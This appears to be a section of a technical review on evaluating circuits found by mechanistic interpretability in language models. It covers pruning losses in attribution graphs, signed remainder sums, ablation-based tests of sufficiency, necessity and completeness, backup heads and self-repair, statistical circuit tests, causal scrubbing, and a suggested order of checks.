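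The errors for SD3.5-medium are so high partly because many of its target features have totals close to zero. The same problem affects FLUX.1 dev, a related model. Its median gap before pruning was 2.55, slightly smaller than the gap for image features in the main model. But its typical total was only 11.8, so its median error was 20.3%, compared with 6.5% for those image features. Researchers should therefore report the gap itself as well as the percentage.

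### A remainder node for each target

Researchers could show the losses by adding a remainder node for each target to the pruned graph. Like an error node, it would have no incoming edges. It would have two edges to its target, one for the sum of the deleted positive edges and one for the sum of the deleted negative edges. In the first example, the feature's surviving edges supply 2.0, and its remainder node would have edges of +4.0 and −3.9. The node's label could also give the number of deleted edges and the size of the largest, here 79 and 0.1.

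The remainder node should be separate from the error nodes, even though scores for pruned graphs count both as error. Researchers can examine what a remainder node contains by restoring some of its edges, whereas an error node holds computation that the transcoder never represented as features.

A remainder node for every target could double the number of nodes and make the graph hard to read again. Researchers could draw only the remainder nodes whose gross total exceeds, say, a quarter of the gross total of the target's surviving edges, and list the rest in a table. They should not choose by net total, because that would hide the remainder node with +4.0 and −3.9.

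A biology study shows why both sums are worth displaying. Passigan and Kellis (2026), in *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling*, trained a neural network to identify which gene had been switched off in a cell. They then specified a desired change in the activity of many genes and used the network to predict which gene to switch off to achieve it. For one candidate gene, the parts of the desired change that supported it added 1.136 to its score and the parts that opposed it subtracted 0.367, for a net of +0.768. When they made the desired change smaller, the sums were +0.110 and −0.060, for a net of +0.050. The net became about fifteen times smaller, but it does not show that the opposing sum rose from about a third of the supporting sum to more than half.

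### Rereading at several thresholds

A remainder node shows how much is missing but not which mechanism the missing edges belong to. Researchers can look for that mechanism by redrawing the graph at several thresholds and checking whether they would still describe the computation the same way. This takes little extra computation, since the scores are already available. The acronym prompt's graphs, for instance, ranged from 27 to 236 nodes across four published thresholds.

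Suppose an output has one edge of +4.0, two of −1.5, ten of +0.1 and thirty of −0.05, for a true total of +0.5. The table shows what different cut-offs keep:

| Cut-off | Edges kept | Total shown | Deleted positive sum | Deleted negative sum | Net deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | +4.0 | +1.0 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| 1.0 | 3 | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.08 | 13 | +2.0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
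| 0.01 | 43 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the highest cut-off, the graph shows one strong path promoting the output. The next cut-off adds two inhibitory edges that offset most of that path's effect, which changes the explanation. Lowering the cut-off to 0.08 adds ten edges but makes the total less accurate, because it restores the small positive edges before the small negative ones. The gross total of the deleted edges falls at every step, from 5.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0. Restoring edges can never raise it, so it is a better guide than the net total to how much is still left out.

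An explanation that stays the same across thresholds can still be wrong. In the earlier example of one edge of +10 and ninety of −0.1, every cut-off from 5 down to 0.2 keeps only the +10 edge. The remainder node would show −9 each time, so comparing thresholds works best when combined with a remainder node.

Some evidence from real models suggests that a graph's size affects what it can explain. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimated the subgraph of each size that best approximates a language model's output. A small subgraph, mostly nodes in early layers, could reconstruct the head of the output distribution (the most likely tokens). A small graph might therefore explain why a token is among the most likely without explaining the rest of the distribution.

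*DifFRACT* compared graphs built with budgets of 500 and 1,500 traced features for 30 targets. The larger budget roughly doubled the average size of the pruned graph, from 317 to 652 nodes. But the rank correlation between the unpruned graph's predictions and the measured effects of ablating single features rose only from 0.66 to 0.69. Larger graphs thus seem to predict the effects of individual features only slightly better. The comparison doesn't show whether a person reading the two graphs would describe the same mechanism.

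The type of pruning rule can matter as well as the threshold. A single ranking for the whole graph can delete nearly everything in a layer where all the values are small. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which draws signed graphs to study why language models fail on benchmark questions, prunes each pair of layers separately to avoid mixing their different scales. *DifFRACT* applies its thresholds separately to the image and text parts of the model for a similar reason. If a path appears only under a layer-by-layer rule, the single ranking may have removed it because the values in its layer are small rather than because the path is unimportant.

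### Sums in a frozen graph

All these sums describe a linear graph in which the attention patterns, normalisation and set of active features are fixed. In the first example, deleting the forty positive edges lowers the feature's input from 2.1 to −1.9 in this graph. In the model, however, the sources of the thirty-nine negative edges might depend on the same forty features. Ablating those features would then also weaken the negative contributions, and the input might barely change.

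A graph that adds up well can still predict the effects of ablation poorly. *DifFRACT*'s graphs are more complete for text features than for image features, as measured by the conservation check. Yet when *DifFRACT* ablated single features in the original model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.55 for text features and 0.68 for image features. The linear correlation, which depends more on the largest effects, was about the same for both (0.74 and 0.77), so the weaker result for text came mainly from features with low or moderate influence. Pruning is most likely to delete such features, and measuring their combined effect requires ablating them together in the model.

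## Testing the pruned remainder by ablation

Ablating the deleted parts together is one of three related interventions, each of which answers a different question about the circuit.

### Three interventions

Let M be the full model, C the circuit and M∖C the pruned remainder. For any set of parts S, let F(S) be the model's average performance on a task when researchers ablate everything outside S, so F(∅) is the performance with everything ablated. Performance could be measured, for example, as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.

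- **Sufficiency:** Researchers keep the circuit and ablate the remainder to find out whether the circuit can produce the behaviour alone. F(C) should be close to F(M).
- **Necessity:** They ablate the circuit and keep the remainder to find out whether the model can manage without the circuit. F(M∖C) should be close to F(∅).
- **Knockout completeness:** They remove the same subset K of the circuit from both the circuit and the full model to find out whether the two respond alike. The gap |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K.

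Knockout completeness includes the other two as special cases. If K is empty, the gap is |F(C) − F(M)|, and if K is the whole circuit, it is |F(∅) − F(M∖C)|.

Other choices of K can reveal backups that both special cases miss. Suppose a backup head in the remainder can replace the circuit's main head, but needs input from other heads in the circuit. Ablating the whole circuit also disables the backup, so the circuit looks necessary. Ablating only the main head leaves the backup's input intact, so the full model keeps working while the circuit alone fails.

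The table shows how to read some combined outcomes when F(M) is 3.0 and F(∅) is 0:

| F(C) | F(M∖C) | Largest knockout gap | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.1 | The circuit accounts for the behaviour on these prompts |
| 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | The remainder contains a second mechanism that works independently |
| 3.0 | 0 | 2.5 | The remainder contains backups that rely on parts of the circuit |
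| 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | The circuit needs something from the remainder, such as a distributed contribution |
| 5.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | The remainder opposes the behaviour |

Denoising, which restores the circuit's original values during a run on another prompt, is a weaker test of sufficiency. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a restored signal can travel through edges outside the circuit, so the remainder may help produce the result.

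### Cancellation inside the remainder

A remainder whose contributions cancel can also produce the result in the first row of the table. Suppose the pruned parts contribute +4.0 and −3.9 to the output. Ablating all of them lowers the output by only 0.1, so the remainder appears to hardly matter. But ablating only the positive part lowers the output by 4.0, and ablating only the negative part raises it by 3.9.

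If effects add up, ablating a set of parts lowers the output by the sum of their contributions. Ablating every part of the remainder with a positive contribution therefore lowers the output the most, and ablating every part with a negative contribution raises it the most. If researchers have each part's signed effect on the output, they can test these two sets in two extra runs instead of searching every possible subset.

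Effects may not add up if the negative part responds to the positive part. Suppose it always subtracts 97.5% of whatever the positive part supplies:

| Ablated | Change if the negative part is independent | Change if the negative part responds |
|---|---|---|
| Positive part | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| Negative part | +3.9 | +3.9 |
| Both | −0.1 | −0.1 |

In the second case, ablating the positive part also removes the negative part's contribution, so researchers who ran only that test would miss the cancellation. Ablating the negative part reveals the cancellation in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers can ablate the positive part again while holding the negative part at its original values. The output then falls by 4.0 in both cases, and any difference from the ordinary ablation measures how much the negative part's contribution changed in response.

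Random subsets provide a check that doesn't depend on having the right signs. If researchers ablate each deleted part with a probability of one half, and the parts contribute a₁, a₂ and so on, the output falls on average by half the net total. The standard deviation across draws is

½ √(Σa²)

This gives different results for three of the remainders from the previous section:

| Deleted parts | Drop, all ablated | Drop, positive part ablated | Drop, random half ablated (mean ± standard deviation) |
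|---|---|---|---|
| Forty of +0.1, thirty-nine of −0.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.05 ± 0.44 |
| Two hundred of +0.02 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 ± 0.14 |
| Five of +0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 ± 0.02 |

The first and last remainders have the same net effect, but ablating random halves of the first changes the output by much more. Random subsets are still a weak substitute for splitting by sign, because most draws mix positive and negative contributions. Even the largest change in a hundred draws would probably be little more than 1, compared with 4.0 for the positive part alone. Random subsets are most useful for finding groups whose joint effect differs from the sum of their individual contributions.

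When ablating features deleted from an attribution graph, it is better to keep the error nodes in place at first and remove them in a separate run. Removing both together would mix the loss from pruning with the transcoders' own errors, and Marks and colleagues found that removing errors can disrupt a model severely. It is also better to freeze attention patterns at first and recompute them in a second run. The result with frozen attention should stay closer to the signed sums, so the second run shows how much of the effect the graph couldn't represent.

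### Zero, average and resampled values

An ablation measures the effect of removing the difference between a component's original value and its replacement. If a component contributes x on this prompt, x̄ on average and x′ on another prompt, zero ablation removes x, mean ablation removes x − x̄ and resample ablation removes x − x′.

Suppose two hundred deleted features each contribute +0.02 on every prompt. Replacing them with zeros removes the full 4.0. Replacing them with their averages or with resampled values doesn't change the output, because each 0.02 is replaced with another 0.02, so the remainder seems irrelevant although it supplies 4.0. If each feature contributed 0.02 on this prompt and 0.015 on average, replacing them with their averages would remove 1.0. This could matter a lot in practice, since about three quarters of the contributions in Oskin's main model came from each component's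 average output.

Whether the constant part should count depends on what researchers want to explain. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads in GPT-2 Small with their averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name comes next but keeps the information that some name does. They did not average over their original prompts because each one repeats a name, and the average would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. Replacing outputs with zeros removes everything, but they found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average as a fixed offset.

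Miller and colleagues demonstrated the difference between ablating with zeros and with resampled values on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. One edge carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input of a given length. A circuit must include this edge if ablation replaces its values with zeros, but can leave it out if ablation resamples them, because the resampled positions are the same as the originals.

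This explains why Conmy and colleagues' method did badly on two compiled models when it ablated with values from other inputs. They had judged it against the circuits that are correct for ablation with zeros. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuits that are correct for values from other inputs, the method recovered both perfectly.

The ablation method can have just as large an effect on the score for a natural behaviour. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for indirect object identification achieves 87% of the full model's logit difference. They ablated whole heads, replaced their outputs with average values and treated each token position separately. Miller and colleagues varied these choices and obtained some scores below 0% and others above 100%. Scores were lower with resampled values than with averages, and lower when they ablated at every position than when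 they treated positions separately. Ablating edges instead of heads gave higher scores, with a median well above 100% when positions were kept separate. That version most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed, and its score suggests that the ablated edges, on balance, reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

The average also hid large errors on single prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Both pairs average 2.5, so dividing one average by the other gives a score of 100%, although the circuit is wrong by 2 on each prompt. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 300%, gives 175%. In the real circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst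 case as well as the average.

Some later tools report several scores instead of looking for one correct method. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present a software library that reports results for several replacement values side by side and compares each circuit with random ones of the same size. Its normalised score is

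(circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where "clean" and "corrupted" are the full model's performance on the original prompt and on a changed one. The library keeps negative scores, which mean that the circuit did worse than the full model on the corrupted prompt. It gives no score when clean and corrupted performance are nearly equal, because dividing by a tiny difference would make the result meaningless.

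### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the best-known hidden part of a remainder by accident. They had found several copies of each type of head in their circuit, so they ablated all three name movers together to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the task. Before the ablation, four of these had already behaved much like name movers, while the other four had attended to names in different ways.

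This discovery led Wang and colleagues to define knockout completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly when the same circuit heads are knocked out of both. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they couldn't test every one. They tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets that a greedy search built one head at a time to make the gap between the circuit and the model as large as possible. The greedy search found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. The subsets it found mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain most of them. Random subsets and whole classes gave small gaps, so those tests alone would have suggested that the circuit was complete.

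A simpler circuit without the backup heads or the negative name movers came closer to the full model's performance, with a difference of about 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. But ablating random subsets of heads and whole classes of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Choosing a circuit by how closely it matches the model's output can therefore favour one that leaves out more of the mechanism.

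Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. They also found that late MLPs normally lower the probability of the most likely token.

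Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, identified two mechanisms that contribute to such compensation. Normalisation rescales what remains after an ablation. In anti-erasure, components that normally erase part of a head's output erase less once the head is ablated. These opposing components respond to the signal they oppose, as in the example where ablating the positive part changed the output by only 0.1.

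### Searching for backups after an ablation

A fully dormant backup contributes nothing on the original prompt, so the signed sums of the remainder can't reveal it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model. When they do, no score based on these measurements can tell them apart.

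Their method, CoAx, starts with a set S of important components that the researcher supplies. It ablates each other component u twice, once with S in place and once with S removed, and scores u by

(size of u's effect with S removed) − (size of u's effect with S in place)

A backup scores highly because its effect grows when S is removed. The size of an effect here is how much the output distribution changes, regardless of direction, so a component that opposes the answer more strongly after the removal can also score highly.

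Gong and colleagues tested CoAx on the name movers in GPT-2 Small. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the known backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. CoAx ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, CoAx's figure fell to about 40%, so its ranking depended on which heads were removed and not just on the amount of damage.

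To measure incompleteness, they compared how much performance falls in the full model and in the circuit when both lose S:

|[F(M) − F(M∖S)] − [F(C) − F(C∖S)]|

Adding eight heads chosen by CoAx to a circuit without backups reduced this gap from 0.47 to 0.24. With eight random heads instead, the gap was about 0.50, and the circuit with the documented backups had a gap of 0.30.

The gap can be small even when the added heads are the wrong ones. Choosing the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal, regardless of their effects before it, reduced the gap further, to 0.18. But when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze those eight heads at their original outputs, performance fell by only 0.03, so those heads did almost none of the repair. Freezing the heads that CoAx chose instead lowered performance by 0.90. The gap is also measured on only one set S, so a small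 gap can't rule out the kind of failure that Wang and colleagues' greedy search found.

The evidence from other models is more limited. In eight models from six other families, circuits for copying repeated text improved more with heads chosen by CoAx than with random ones. CoAx also did better than a harder baseline, each model's next most likely heads for this task, in five of the eight.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for backups and found none. They studied how four models continue sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing. Circuits that recovered at least 85% of the behaviour needed 1.7% of the edges in one model and 7–13% in the others. Ablating only the 20 highest-scoring edges reduced recovery to 1–6%. No other set of 20 edges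 they tried reduced it below 58%.

Punzo and colleagues then deleted each circuit and repeated the search on the remaining edges. No new circuit recovered even 0.1% of the behaviour. When they deleted only the top 20 edges, the best new circuits recovered 2–6%. They conclude that there is no strong compact backup, but note that redundancy could come from a much larger, distributed set of edges, or from a backup that appears only with other data or another measure of performance.

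Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about the remainder. First, the deleted edges probably included the connection from the input to the first MLP, since it had one of the highest scores in the circuits. Any backup that relies on the same early information would then fail too, like the backup head that needs other parts of the circuit. Second, the search ranked edges by absolute score. If the remainder contained strong edges of both signs, the search would have added them together, and they could have cancelled in every circuit it tried. Splitting the remaining edges by sign would test for this.

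### Statistical tests of circuits

Deciding whether F(C) is close enough to F(M) requires some standard of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. With the tolerance used in the experiments, the circuit's share can be between 40% and 60%.
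- **Independence:** After researchers ablate the circuit, the remainder's performance on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove one of the added edges at a time.

They applied the tests to two circuits compiled into tiny models and four that researchers had found in trained models:

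| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Copying repeated text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation strings | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a year with a later one | Fail | Fail | Fail |

None of the circuits from trained models passed all three tests, and the two from GPT-2 Small passed none. Passing is also weak evidence, because a circuit passes the equivalence or independence test whenever the data don't show a clear violation. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss real differences.

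The equivalence test counts how often a circuit outscores the full model, but not by how much. A circuit that scores 5 too high on half of the prompts and 5 too low on the rest would pass, while one that scores 0.01 too low on every prompt would fail. The test therefore doesn't detect errors that cancel across prompts.

The minimality test can miss distributed contributions. It would probably mark each of the two hundred small edges in the earlier 203-input example as unnecessary, although removing them all switches the feature off. Shi and colleagues addressed this by removing edges cumulatively, starting with those with the smallest individual effects. Removing about half of the year circuit's edges together, or about 20% of the indirect object circuit's, had little effect on how well each circuit matched the model. In the indirect object circuit, the match alternately improved and worsened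 as more edges were removed, which Shi and colleagues link to components such as the negative name movers.

Shi and colleagues also found that the two GPT-2 circuits matched the full model better than random circuits containing 90% of its edges did. Surprisingly, in the necessity tests, ablating either GPT-2 circuit with resampled values moved the output further from the full model's than ablating the entire model did. They warn that necessity tests with resampled values may reflect quirks of the data, and the pattern disappeared when they used zeros instead.

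A remainder that opposes the circuit could have the same effect. If the circuit contributes +5 and the remainder −2, the full output is 3. Ablating everything gives 0, a change of 3, while ablating only the circuit gives −2, a change of 5. Splitting the remainder by sign could show whether this explains the result.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablation tests which components matter, but not whether a researcher has correctly described what they do. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests the description. The researcher states what information each component carries, then replaces the component's value with its value on another prompt where that information is the same. If the description is right, performance should hardly change.

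For example, a researcher might claim that certain heads carry only the position of a repeated name. Ablating the heads would show that they affect performance, but not what information they carry. Causal scrubbing would test the claim by replacing their outputs with values from a sentence that repeats a different name in the same position. In the indirect object circuit, performance should fall, because Wang and colleagues found that these heads also carry the name's identity.

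Causal scrubbing replaces the values of parts the researcher calls irrelevant with their values on random prompts. It can use different prompts for different paths, which can break up a cancellation. Suppose two deleted parts contribute +4.0 and −3.9 on half of all prompts, and +1.0 and −0.9 on the other half. If both take their values from the same prompt, they always add up to 0.1. If they take values from separate prompts, the possible sums are 0.1, 0.1, 3.1 and −2.9.

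Errors can still cancel in the final score. Those four sums average 0.1, so the average output looks almost unchanged, although the average absolute error is 1.5. The average loss is somewhat less prone to this, because a wrong answer raises the loss more than extra confidence in a right one lowers it. With two possible answers and a normal logit difference of 2, the loss is 0.13. Changing the difference to 5 on half of the runs and −1 on the other half keeps the average difference at 2 but raises the average loss to 0.66. But the average loss can stay the same if the scrubbed model fails one prompt that the original gets right and succeeds on another that the original fails. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt avoids both problems.

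The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. To treat every path separately, researchers have to expand the model into a tree with one branch per path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. GPT-2 Small has about 95 quadrillion paths, before counting token positions. This figure is calculated in the same way as the number of attention routes inside a single edge, but also includes the choice of passing through or around each MLP. Miller and colleagues omitted these tests from their experiments for this reason.

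### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least compute, since a failure there often makes the more demanding ones unnecessary. The table gives a possible order for a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 Small. One evaluation is one run of the model on all test prompts, and the counts exclude the runs needed to collect replacement values.

| Step | Check | Evaluations |
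|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full model, and everything ablated with zero, average and resampled values | 4 |
| 2 | Circuit alone and remainder alone, with the same three kinds of value | 6 |
| 3 | Positive and negative parts of the remainder, ablated separately | 2 |
| 4 | Knockouts of seven classes of heads, from the circuit and the full model | 14 |
| 5 | A hundred random halves of the remainder | 100 |
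| 6 | A CoAx search for backups among 141 heads | 284 |
| 7 | Comparison with a hundred random circuits, for sufficiency and necessity | 200 |
| 8 | Minimality test with 10,000 random edges | 20,000 |

If the circuit performs badly on its own at step 2, researchers should restore parts of the remainder before trying knockouts, which could lower its performance only a little further. A large effect at step 3 is a reason to split the remainder further, by layer or token position, and to repeat the ablation on each piece. Step 6 is worthwhile mainly when a knockout at step 4 does less damage to the full model than to the circuit.

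Attribution graphs need a different approach to step 6 because they contain many more components. With 5,000 active features, CoAx would take about 10,000 evaluations for each set S, so researchers would have to group the features first and test individual features only within groups whose effect grows. Causal scrubbing is practical only for circuits with few enough paths to list, and it is most useful after the other checks have settled which components belong in the circuit.
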